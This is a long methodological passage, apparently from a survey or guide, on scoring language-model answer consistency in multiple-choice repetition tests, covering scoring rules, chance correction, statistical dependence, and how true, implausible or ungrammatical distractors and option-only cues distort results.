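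Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, use a rule between these two. They ask the identical question ten times and call an answer consistent if the model gives it at least nine times. They consider requiring ten out of ten excessive, because a model would reliably meet that standard only if it gave the same answer with a probability above 0.9999.

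The table shows how the three rules score a model that chooses its response with the same probability $p$ in every question, independently of its other choices. The last column also gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and its expected value.

| $p$ | Chance of ten out of ten | Chance of at least nine out of ten | Average over 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
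| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| 0.20 (guessing among five) | 0.0000001 | 0.000004 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |

The strict rule almost never passes a pure guess, but it also fails two out of five responses that the model would keep 95% of the time. Averaging separates moderately stable responses from very unstable ones, which the strict rule treats alike. However, the strict rule can require fewer questions because the test stops at the first switch. A response with $p=0.5$ needs two questions on average under the strict rule, while averaging always needs 20.

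The rules also give different results when one distractor is strong. The model in the earlier example names Sydney as Australia's capital and switches only when Canberra is offered, which happens in about three questions out of 20. Its expected Cons is 0.85, which looks like a fairly stable answer. Under the strict rule, a test of ten such questions would score 0 in 80% of cases, because Canberra would appear at least once. The strict rule is better at exposing this kind of error, but it gives the same score for an accidental switch to Perth, so an examiner should record which option the model switched to.

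If an outside source such as Wikipedia is available, Zheng and colleagues combine the strict score with a fact check. A response that the source supports gets 1 if it is consistent and 0.8 if it isn't. If the source neither supports nor contradicts the response, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and if the source contradicts it, they are 0.2 and 0. Consistency adds 0.2 in every case, so a consistent response never scores higher than an inconsistent one that did better on the fact check.

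### Separating correct responses from wrong ones

Zheng, Lapata and Pan want a model to be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. They average Cons separately over the $N_{\text{correct}}$ correct responses and the $N_{\text{wrong}}$ wrong ones:

$$C_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{correct}}}\sum_{\text{correct}}\text{Cons}(q,r),\qquad C^{s}_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\text{Cons}(q,r).$$

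The superscript $s$ stands for "seen", because these 3,000 questions concern facts that were on Wikipedia before the models' training ended. $C^{u}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same average for the 3,000 unanswerable questions about future events and invented people. The overall $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the mean of the two.

They then combine these averages with the shares of correct and wrong responses to the answerable questions ($CR$ and $WR$) and the share of uninformative responses, such as "I do not know", to the unanswerable ones ($UR$). This gives the net consistently correct rate (NCCR) and the inconsistent/uninformative rate (IUR):

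$$\text{NCCR}=CR\cdot C_{\text{correct}}-WR\cdot C^{s}_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{IUR}=1-(1-UR)\cdot C^{u}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

With four sample questions in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 61.17% of the answerable questions correctly and 28.97% wrongly. Its consistency was 85.16% on the correct responses and 57.43% on the wrong ones. Multiplying each rate by its consistency gives 52.09% and 16.64%, and the NCCR is the difference, 35.45%. On the unanswerable questions, 94.70% of its responses were uninformative, and its consistency on the remaining 5.30% was 19.62%. The IUR is therefore 1 − 0.0530 × 0.1962, or 98.96%.

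The NCCR is the average score per question. A correct response scores its Cons, a wrong response scores the negative of its Cons, and an uninformative response scores zero.

The IUR is harder to interpret because inconsistent inventions raise it almost as much as admissions of ignorance. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave an uninformative response to only 4.73% of the unanswerable questions. Its IUR was still 77.99%, because it chose its invented answers again only 23.10% of the time. A model that made up an answer to every question and then guessed uniformly among the five options would have an expected IUR of 80%.

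Some of the averages also depend on very few responses. Gemma-Instruct-7B gave an uninformative response to 99.97% of the 3,000 unanswerable questions, leaving one wrong response. The model chose this response again in six of 20 questions, so $C^{u}_{\text{wrong}}$ is 30%. $C_{\text{wrong}}$ gives equal weight to answerable and unanswerable questions, so this one response counts as much towards the model's published 51.17% as its roughly 485 wrong responses to answerable questions combined.

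One published entry for the same model doesn't fit the formula. Its wrong rate of 16.17% and consistency of 72.34% should give a consistently wrong rate of 11.70%, but the paper lists 4.46%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. With a consistently wrong rate of 11.70%, the NCCR would be 0.3% instead of the published 7.55%.

### Correcting for chance

A Cons of 0.2 is what uniform guessing among five options would produce. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, test whether models judge their own outputs by the same criteria they used to produce them. They correct the agreement rate $C$ for the rate expected by chance:

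$$C^{\text{adj}}=\frac{C-p_{\text{ch}}}{1-p_{\text{ch}}}.$$

A corrected score of 0 means chance level and 1 means full agreement. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a chance level of 0.2, the formula lowers consistency from 0.85 to 0.81 on correct responses and from 0.57 to 0.47 on wrong responses to answerable questions. On the unanswerable questions, the corrected score is almost exactly 0, as one would expect of a model that guesses when it has nothing stored.

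The escape option, "unsure", complicates the correction for chance. A model that guesses but never chooses "unsure" is choosing among four options, so its chance level is 0.25. A model that cannot answer the questions may sensibly choose "unsure" almost every time and still get a negative corrected score. In one of Zheng, Lapata and Pan's settings, Llama3Instruct-8B kept its wrong responses to unanswerable questions only 3.8% of the time, far below chance.

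The formula also assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to choose each option. If the model can reject two of the three distractors as absurd and ignores the escape option, it guesses between its response and the third distractor, and keeps its response half the time. The corrected score is then 0.375, even though the model is guessing. The strict rule would still fail almost all such responses, since the probability of keeping the response in all ten questions is about 0.001. But if all three distractors were absurd in every question, the response would pass under either rule.

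### Why repeated questions are not independent

A model stores some facts much more firmly than others, so raising its average consistency to the tenth power doesn't reliably predict how many responses pass the strict test. Suppose the model always keeps half of its responses and keeps each of the others with a probability of 0.6 each time. Its average consistency is 0.8, which would predict a pass rate of 11%. The actual rate would be just over 50%, with nearly all the passing responses coming from the first half.

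Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, provide data that show this pattern. They asked each of 1,273 medical exam questions ten times, with the same five options in a different order each time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly 56.8% of the time on average, and it answered 39.0% of the questions correctly in all ten orders. If it had the same 56.8% chance on every question and its ten answers were independent, it would answer only about 0.35% of the questions correctly in all ten orders.

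Questions about the same response also share distractors. Zheng, Lapata and Pan have 20 distractors to fill 60 places, so each one appears about three times. If the model picks a distractor once, it will probably pick it again, so the 20 choices provide less information than 20 independent ones would. The standard errors in the table above are therefore only approximate.

This matters more when someone compares two models. With 1,000 responses and 20 questions for each, treating all 20,000 choices as independent would give a standard error of 0.003 for an average of 0.8. If the model either kept a given response on all 20 questions or on none, the standard error would be 0.013, because there would be only 1,000 independent results. It is safer to compute one score for each response and estimate the error from how much these scores vary.

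Small tests can leave large standard errors in the scores. In one of Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, the model changes a question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, then answers the changed question. Claude Opus 4.5 had a corrected score of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.21, and GPT-5.2 had 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16. The difference of 0.18 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.26, so this test can't show which model is more consistent.

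### Reporting accuracy and consistency together

Instead of choosing between an average and a strict rule, Cavalin and colleagues report a whole range of thresholds in *CAT*. For question $i$, let $RC_i$ be the share of versions that the model answers correctly. Their minimum-consistency accuracy is the share of the $N$ questions for which this reaches a threshold $c$:

$$\text{MCA}(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}[RC_i\ge c].$$

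Plotting MCA for every $c$ from 0 to 1 gives a curve that falls as the requirement becomes stricter. Its value at $c = 1$ is the share of questions that the model always answers correctly. A model that was always right would have a flat line at 1.

The ranking of two models can change along the curve. On the medical questions, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B had a higher average accuracy than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 65.9% against 56.8%. But it answered only 33.2% of the questions correctly in all ten orders, against 39.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Cavalin and colleagues also summarise each curve in one number, CORE, by multiplying the area under it by a measure of how closely its shape matches the flat line. Publishing the curve is more informative, because CORE favours the medical model by 0.424 to 0.318 and doesn't show that it did worse at the strictest threshold.

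CAT needs an answer key, but its idea also works for a test built around the model's response. If $RC_i$ is replaced with Cons, the curve shows what share of responses the model keeps in at least half, at least 90%, or all of the questions. An examiner with an answer key could draw separate curves for true and false responses, which would show whether the model drops false responses more often than true ones.

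### Before comparing two scores

To interpret a score, a reader first needs to know how many options each question had. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) made 26 versions of each medical question by reordering, removing or replacing options. BioMistral-7B scored 38% on the original questions and 58% on average over the 26 versions, many of which were easier because they had only two or three options. When the researchers kept only versions with five options, the average was 43%. GPT-4o's average fell less, from 90% to 86%.

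The score also depends on the source and number of distractors, because a long list generated for the particular response is more likely to contain a strong competitor than a few random names. Which responses are tested affects the score too. Zheng and colleagues discarded every question to which any of their three models gave an empty, repetitive or "I don't know" response, so their scores describe only questions that all three models attempted.

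A model that chooses the escape option "None of the above" rejects its earlier response, whereas one that chooses "unsure" only withdraws it. Both rules count either choice the same as a switch to a rival answer. If a model keeps its response in 12 of 20 questions, its Cons is 0.6 whether it chose "unsure" or another name in the other eight.

The sample questions in a prompt can influence how often a model uses the escape option. In Zheng and colleagues' prompt for open questions, one sample answer is that Germany leads the world football rankings. Their multiple-choice prompt repeats this question and lists Germany as an option, but marks "None of above" as correct. This example shows the model that it may reject all the listed names, and it also happens to abandon the answer given in the open-question prompt.

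Changing the order of the options can alone make a model switch answers. In the ten-order experiment, the options stayed the same and the model always picked its most probable token, so every switch came from the order. In TrustScore, the distractors change from question to question, so a switch could come from a new distractor or a new position. An examiner can separate these two causes by showing each set of options in several orders, which also reveals any preference for a particular letter.

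Finally, a reader needs to know the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 53% of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 11% at 1.0. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did so on 98% at 0.3 and 94% at 1.0.

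Newer models can also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports agreement over ten identical runs at a temperature of 0.2, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on two survey questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. The models were predicting how people would respond, so the figures may differ when models recall stored facts. An examiner can measure this variation by repeating some questions unchanged and counting how often the model's choice changes.

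## What happens when a distractor is true, implausible or ungrammatical?

A model may also drop its response because a distractor answers the question just as well. Such true distractors lower the consistency score, while implausible and ungrammatical ones usually raise it. These errors can offset each other when scores are averaged, so a moderate score is not evidence that the distractors were sound.

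### Distractors that are also right

Zheng and colleagues' prompt includes a sample question about a pop song that treats "English Power pop band the Outfield" as a wrong answer, although power pop is a style of rock and the option names the right performers. The program repeats the sample questions in every round, so each round shows the tested model a correct answer treated as wrong.

True distractors have several causes, and each needs its own check:

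| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge base lacks a true fact | A film's cast list omits one of the actors | Look in a second source |
| The relation has several correct answers | Switzerland and Austria both border Germany | Exclude every listed answer, or drop the relation |
| One thing has several names | New York City and the Big Apple | Compare lists of aliases |
| One answer is broader than the other | A rock band and a power pop band | Look for links such as "part of" and "kind of" |
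| The fact changed | Germany led the football rankings in early 2018, France by that August | Put a date in the question |

Matching by type doesn't prevent any of this. Suppose a model is asked to name a neighbour of Germany and answers Switzerland, and the program draws thirty of the world's other 193 countries at random as distractors. Germany has eight more neighbours, and at least one of them will appear in about three-quarters of such tests. A model that always picks a neighbour, choosing at random when a question lists more than one, would fail the strict ten-round test about half the time. If the score is averaged over questions instead, a single true distractor that appears in three of 20 questions would lower the same model's score by only 0.075 on average.

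Even a distractor unrelated to the question can be true. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, took 1,000 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and replaced the wrong options with city names. The models they tested still failed on 30 questions, and the city names were the cause in 21 of them. Fifteen of those 21 contained a negation, such as a request for the option that does not belong to some group, which almost any city satisfies. In the other six, which were often about locations, a city was a plausible answer.

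### When the distractor corrects the response

If the response is false, a distractor can be the correct answer, such as Canberra when the response is that Australia's capital is Sydney. Switching to Canberra lowers the score, which is right for a false response, but the switch also shows that the model can recognise a correct answer it didn't produce.

The usual check from exam writing is therefore unsuitable here. In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025), for example, the program keeps only the new options that a language model judges incorrect. For the Sydney response, this would remove Canberra. An examiner should instead check whether the distractor and the response could both be correct. This rules out Austria as a distractor for Switzerland, since both can border Germany, but keeps Canberra, since Sydney and Canberra can't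 both be the capital. This check doesn't require an answer key, and an entailment model can do part of the work.

Recent models often reject their own weak answers when shown a better one. *Chronologic* took models' free-form answers that had scored below 0.5 and asked each model to choose between its own answer and an authentic one from the period. The reasoning models chose the authentic answer in 71% to 84% of cases. Those questions called for writing that fitted a historical setting, so some models may simply have recognised genuine old prose. The rate for questions about capitals or birthplaces could be quite different.

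When the correct answer is missing from the options, a model should choose "none of the above", but smaller models usually don't. Song and Park replaced the correct option with "No Answer" and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU, the models chose "No Answer" only 17.1% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they chose it 40.8% of the time. Adding such an option therefore does little to stop a model from choosing a false answer when the other answers are implausible.

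### How well automatic checks find true distractors

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, built a detector for options that are correct. Given a passage, a question and one option, it estimates the probability that the option answers the question. The examiner sets a threshold above which an option counts as correct. A lower threshold catches more true distractors but also rejects more good ones.

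The detector was tested on reading exams, with the official answers treated as correct and all other options as wrong. On school and college questions, it found 72.7% of the correct options, and 80.1% of the options it labelled correct were official answers. On a set of Cambridge English questions, these figures fell to 65.8% and 62.2%. At these settings, the detector missed 27% to 34% of correct options even when given the relevant passage. For a closed-book question, it would have to use its stored facts, which are least reliable for obscure subjects.

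Larger language models do better, but the task is difficult even for people. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) generated multiple-choice questions from British public health guidance and treated "multiple correct answers" as a separate type of error. Two experts checked 150 of the questions and agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.39. Chance agreement, calculated from those two figures, was about 69%, because most of the questions were acceptable. The remaining disagreements went to a panel with a third expert.

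In a test on low-quality questions from an early version of the system, screening with Llama-3-70B would have cut the share of faulty questions from about 16% to 8%. The screening rejected 44% of the questions in that early sample. If both results describe the same questions, about three-quarters of the rejected ones were valid. Better prompts and a newer model for writing the questions later reduced the rejection rate to about 8%. Improving the generator may therefore be more efficient than heavily filtering its output.

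Answer keys contain errors too. Zheng and colleagues found wrong official answers in the question sets they used and told their annotators to search the internet instead of relying on the key.

### Implausible distractors

The city names show how much a model's accuracy can rise when the wrong options are absurd. The table gives the average accuracy of Song and Park's three models.

| Test | Original distractors | City names |
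|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.4% | 99.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 60.2% | 98.6% |

The models had the same stored knowledge in both conditions. On MMLU they got about two in five of the original questions wrong, but nearly all of these errors disappeared in the other condition. To choose a chemical compound over three cities, a model only needs to know that the question is about chemistry. Song and Park always included the correct answer in the options, so their experiment doesn't measure how often a model would keep a false response. But a false response that fits the topic would have the same advantage over the cities, so a consistency test would count it as stable.

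*From Understanding to Generation* seems at first to show that the choice of distractors hardly matters. Hangya, Küch and Gold wanted to follow a model's progress during training with little compute, so they turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. For distractors, they used either random answers to other questions or three wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-70B. They tested eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters at several stages of training and measured how closely the multiple-choice scores followed those on the original open questions.

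| Correlation with open-question scores | Random | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, within each model | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Trivia, all models pooled | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Trivia, ranking of models | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| School maths, within each model | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| School maths, all models pooled | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| School maths, ranking of models | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Neither kind is clearly better by this measure. But correlation ignores the level of the scores. If a model improves from 20% to 40% on open questions and from 80% to 90% with random distractors, the two sets of scores can correlate perfectly. Random distractors may therefore be good enough to show that a model is improving, while showing little about whether it has stored a particular answer. A consistency test depends on whether the model has stored the answer, and for that purpose the gap between random and ApprOpt distractors is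 large.

The results also varied with model size. For models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the ranking correlation was 0.52 higher with random distractors than with model-written ones. For models with about 7 billion, it was 0.07 higher with model-written distractors. Hangya and colleagues suspect that weak models often give answers unrelated to the question, so random options can mislead them, while better models make smaller mistakes. Current models are far more capable than these, which is a further reason to test them with close distractors.

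Their question about which European country first abolished capital punishment shows how a more plausible distractor can turn out to be true. The official answer is Norway, and the model-written distractors are Germany, Italy and Poland. Italy abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes in 1889, sixteen years before Norway, although Mussolini's government later restored it. Portugal and San Marino had acted even earlier. A well-informed model might therefore reject Norway, and the test would record an error. With the random options, the model would still choose Norway because no other option is a country.

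### Grading how confusable a wrong answer is

Distractors can be more or less plausible. *KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the answers in 14,860 facts with substitutes at six levels of closeness to the true answer. John Lennon died in New York City, so a false version might be "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" Liverpool is a city, like New York, and the knowledge base links it directly to Lennon. A substitute such as the painting *Mona Lisa* has neither feature. Each of the ten models first answered a question about the true fact, and got the false versions only if it accepted that fact. The table gives the average share of false versions that the models rejected, for four of the six levels.

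| Substitute | Art | People | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within five links of the subject, same type as the answer | 69.8% | 63.0% | 75.1% |
| Within five links, different type | 82.9% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
| Not linked, same type | 78.1% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| Not linked, different type | 87.9% | 85.2% | 94.5% |

Both features made a false answer harder to reject, and together they lowered the rejection rate by 18 to 22 percentage points. Even GPT-4 rejected only 78.3% of the closest substitutes in questions about people, compared with 98.8% of the most remote ones. By this measure, a distractor for the temple question should be someone with a recorded connection to Jerusalem or its temple, which Gopala III lacks.

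Some of the models tended to give the same answer whatever the question. Llama2-13B-Chat accepted only 19.1% of the true facts about art and rejected at least 87.6% of the false ones. Baichuan2-13B-Chat accepted 90.2% of the true facts but rejected only 41.4% of the closest false versions. Checking first that a model accepts the true fact doesn't remove this problem, since a model that always answers yes will pass. A multiple-choice question avoids it because the model has to choose one answer over another.

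The close substitutes may also include more true answers, which would make them seem harder to reject than they are. For example, a country where someone lived for decades may have granted them citizenship that the knowledge base doesn't record. Park and colleagues, who also tested false statements one at a time, mostly found closer substitutes no harder to reject. The two studies used different models, languages and wording, so it is unclear why their results differ. Neither result shows how the same substitutes would perform beside the correct answer.

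### Ungrammatical distractors

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), a study of HellaSwag, explains that errors in a distractor can make an item easier because the model gives the faulty text a lower probability, while errors in the question or the correct answer can make it harder. TrustScore's program edits only the distractors, so errors such as "a Hot dog chicken patty" tend to raise the score.

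Zhu and colleagues found several such errors when they checked a trial batch of 1,000 facts. One fact was that the character Daredevil appears in the work *Daredevil*. The program replaced the name in both places and produced "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?" They then excluded facts in which the subject's name contains the answer. Other relations did not fit the sentence pattern and produced questions such as "Is John Lennon languages spoken English?"

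These problems are worse in languages where words change form depending on their role in the sentence. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich compared two ways of translating the same facts. The older method translates a template such as "[X] was born in [Y]" and then inserts the names. In Russian, this gives the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya a masculine verb. The other method inserts the names first, then translates the whole English sentence with Google Translate. They counted Llama-2-7B as knowing a fact if it ranked the correct answer above every one of up to 50 distractors of the same type.

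| Language | Template | Whole sentence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | +23.9 |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | +17.8 |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | +9.1 |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | +7.4 |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | +7.2 |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | +3.9 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | +3.7 |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | −0.3 |

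With 50 distractors, random ranking would put the correct answer first about 2% of the time, so the model did no better than chance with the Chinese templates. Scores improved in seven of the nine languages. The model was the same throughout, so a low score in one of these languages can reflect the wording of the test more than gaps in the model's knowledge.

Grammar explains only part of the gain. Semenov and Sennrich attribute most of the improvement in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have few word endings to get wrong, to better translations of the relations. The Czech template had translated "capital" as *kapitál*, which means money. With the right word, the score for naming a country's capital rose from 52% to 89%. Google Translate also sometimes gave the model extra information by adding a clarification, such as that *The Pianist* is a film. For the four Slavic languages, they also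 had GPT-4o-mini translate the sentences with the names fixed in advance. This raised the scores by at most 3.6 points, and in Croatian it lowered them by 5.4.

In the Slavic languages, a correct answer with the right ending ranked about six to nine places higher, on average, than the same answer in its dictionary form. The correct answer counted in either form, so a distractor that appears only in its dictionary form would start at a disadvantage, even if the model had stored nothing about the fact. Accepting every alias of the correct answer also raised the scores, but didn't change which kind of translation worked best.

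A fault distorts a comparison less when all the options share it, as with Ammar Khodja and colleagues' faulty English templates. An examiner should therefore insert each distractor into the complete sentence, adjust its ending and article, and rewrite the response in the same way.

### Counting who chooses each option

Exam researchers judge a distractor by whether anyone chooses it. Song and Park cite a common guideline that each distractor should attract about 5% of test-takers, unless more than 90% answer the question correctly. A question with three distractors can't meet this guideline once more than 85% answer correctly, because fewer than 15% of test-takers are left to choose the distractors.

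Many distractors are never chosen. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) gave students reading questions in Portuguese, some written by people and some by language models. Every distractor attracted at least one student in 57.6% of the human-written questions, but in only 36.0% of those from the weakest generator. These percentages depend on the number of test-takers. A distractor that 5% of people would choose has a 36% chance of not being chosen by anyone in a group of 20.

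The 5% rule doesn't separate tempting wrong answers from correct ones, so *From Model to Classroom* also compares students of different ability. The strongest students should choose the official answer more often than any distractor, and the share of students choosing it should rise steadily with ability. If the strongest students prefer a distractor, the answer key may be wrong.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, carried out such an analysis with 189 language models, released between 2019 and May 2026, and 31,554 questions. They start from a standard model in which the probability of choosing option $k$ depends on the test-taker's ability $\theta$:

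$$p_k(\theta)=\frac{e^{a_k\theta+c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta+c_j}}.$$

The number $c_k$ describes how attractive the option is in general, and $a_k$ describes how its attractiveness changes with ability. Fei and colleagues add terms for overconfidence, a preference for certain positions, and guessing on hard questions.

They then calculate the Fisher information of each question, which measures how precisely an answer to it reveals the test-taker's ability. It is high when a small change in ability would noticeably change the probabilities of the options. Doubling it is worth as much as asking twice as many questions of the same kind. In the basic model it splits into two parts:

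$$I(\theta)=P(1-P)(a_g-m)^2+(1-P)\,v.$$

$P$ is the probability of the correct option $g$, and $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of $a_k$ among the wrong options, weighted by each option's probability. The first part comes from knowing whether the answer was right, and the second from knowing which wrong option the test-taker chose.

If a question has three options, the correct one might have $a=1$ and the two distractors $a=0$ and $a=-1$. When half the test-takers answer correctly and the rest split evenly between the distractors, the two parts are 0.5625 and 0.125, so recording which distractor they chose adds 22%. When only 10% answer correctly and the rest split evenly, the parts are 0.2025 and 0.225, so it adds 111%. If both distractors had the same $a$, it would add nothing, however often each was chosen.

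Across all the questions, recording which wrong choice a model made added 101% on average. In one question, the answer is "the Sun", and "Saturn" attracts models with partial knowledge. Fei and colleagues call a distractor informative if it is the most likely choice at some level of ability. Newer tests tend to have more informative distractors, and many recent tests average more than one per question.

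The extra information matters most in short tests. With thousands of questions, right-or-wrong scores alone gave a ranking that correlated at 0.979 with the ranking from the full data. But the option-level method needed only 41 well-chosen questions to reach a Kendall's tau of 0.85 with the ranking from the full set. A consistency test asks 10 or 20 questions about a response, which is another reason to record which option the model switches to.

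The same curves can reveal a possible error in the answer key. If a distractor has a larger $a_k$ than the official answer, sufficiently able models will be more likely to choose the distractor. Either it is correct or strong models share a misconception, and a person has to check which. Like other uses of item response theory, this analysis suits a fixed set of questions, not distractors generated around a single model's response.

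### Judging distractors from one model's probabilities

Song and Park's audit works with fewer models because it uses the probability of every option. They set aside the model's preferred option, rescale the probabilities of the others to add up to 1, and calculate how evenly they are spread:

$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_i p'_i\log_2 p'_i}{\log_2(k-1)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of options and $p'_i$ are the rescaled probabilities. The result is 1 if the remaining options are equally likely and close to 0 if one of them has almost all the probability.

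When the four options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the measure is about 0.27. This low value could mean that two distractors are useless, but the third may be excellent or even correct. When the preferred option has a probability of 0.997 and each distractor has 0.001, the measure is 1, although the model gives almost no probability to any distractor. The measure therefore has to be interpreted alongside the probability of the preferred option, and Song and Park plot each question by both numbers on a map they call a probability landscape.

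The average distance between questions on this map was largest for MMLU, at 0.479, and smallest for ARC, at 0.404. This distance measures how varied the questions are, not their quality. For single questions, the $H_{\text{norm}}$ values from different models were almost uncorrelated, so Song and Park don't use them to judge individual distractors.

For that purpose they use the city names. If a model still misses the official answer when all the other options are cities, something may be wrong with the question. Of the thirty questions that failed this check, nine had possible faults, including three wrong answer keys and three ambiguous descriptions. But among 373 MMLU questions that experts had also reviewed, the check flagged only two of the nine faulty ones. Adding a language model's judgement raised this to four, but with seven false alarms. The method can identify a few questions for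 humans to review first, but passing the check is weak evidence that a question is sound.

### An order for the checks

1. Correct the form first. Put every option into the complete sentence, fix its grammar, and remove duplicates and aliases. These steps are cheap, and a faulty sentence would distort any later measurement of plausibility.
2. Search the knowledge base for other correct answers, broader and narrower terms, and former answers. Add a date where the fact can change, and rewrite questions that contain a negation.
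3. Ask a language model unrelated to the generator whether each distractor and the response could both be correct. Remove those that could, and keep those that contradict the response, even if they may be true.
4. Let several other models answer the questions, and replace distractors that almost none of them choose.
5. Have a person read the most popular distractors, since these are the likeliest to be correct.
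6. After the test, look at every switch. If the new choice is compatible with the response, discard that question. If it contradicts the response, count the switch and find out which answer is true.

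## Can a model pick out its answer without knowing it is right?

A set of options can reveal the response even when every distractor is false, plausible and well written. The cue then comes from how the options compare with each other, so checking them one at a time won't find it.

### Shared wording

TrustScore's program changes one part of the response at a time, and not always the same part, so the response tends to be the option most similar to the others. In the sandwich question from Zheng and colleagues' prompt, each option has two parts, a description ("breaded") and a food ("chicken patty"). The table shows the number of parts in which each option differs from the other three.

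| Option | Differences from each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A breaded chicken patty (response) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| A Hot dog chicken patty | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| A breaded Bacon | 1, 2, 1 | 4 |
| A breaded Teriyaki chicken | 1, 2, 1 | 4 |

The response has the lowest total because every distractor is one change away from it, while distractors that change different parts are two changes away from each other. Someone who has never heard of a McChicken could find the response by taking the most common entry for each part, "breaded" (three of four) and "chicken patty" (two of four). The same method works on the pop-song question, where three options contain "English" and two contain "rock".

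Guides to exam writing call this cue convergence. One way to prevent it is to change the same part in every distractor, as in the prompt's football question, where only the country varies. Every option is then one change away from each of the others, so all four totals are 3. Another way is to balance the overlaps. The options "breaded chicken patty", "breaded fish fillet", "grilled chicken patty" and "grilled fish fillet" each have a total of 4. Sun and Wang's way of combining substitutes produces this pattern if the question uses all three resulting distractors.

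The way the program builds the options suggests that models exploit convergence in a consistency test, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. Their prompt might encourage it, though. The options vary in different parts in only two of its five sample questions, and in both, the option marked as correct shares the most wording with the others.

A related experiment suggests that such patterns can matter. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. With the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right option 38.6% of the time before the replacement and 16.8% after it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Replacements chosen for their similarity to the question resembled each other, which made the right answer the odd one out. Choosing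 them for their similarity to the right answer reversed the bias instead of removing it.

### Answering from the options alone

Researchers usually look for giveaways in the options by hiding the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. Training taught the model what right answers tend to look like, so these figures measure how much information the options contain. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro.

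More capable models do well without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three tests, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, the school science test. One hidden question asked which item could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

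Other successes required knowledge. Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of written reasoning and found models recalling facts, ruling out false statements and guessing the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model then chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these texts passed three standard checks. A high score without the question can therefore come from stored facts as well as from carelessly written options.

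After the questions that one model can guess are removed, a stronger model can still guess many of the rest. Ovcharov started with 11,990 questions, where most options are complete legal statements, and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had guessed correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku's score fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Ovcharov also checked whether models had memorised the exam, which had been public since 2024. Gemini could reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it did no better on those questions than on the others.

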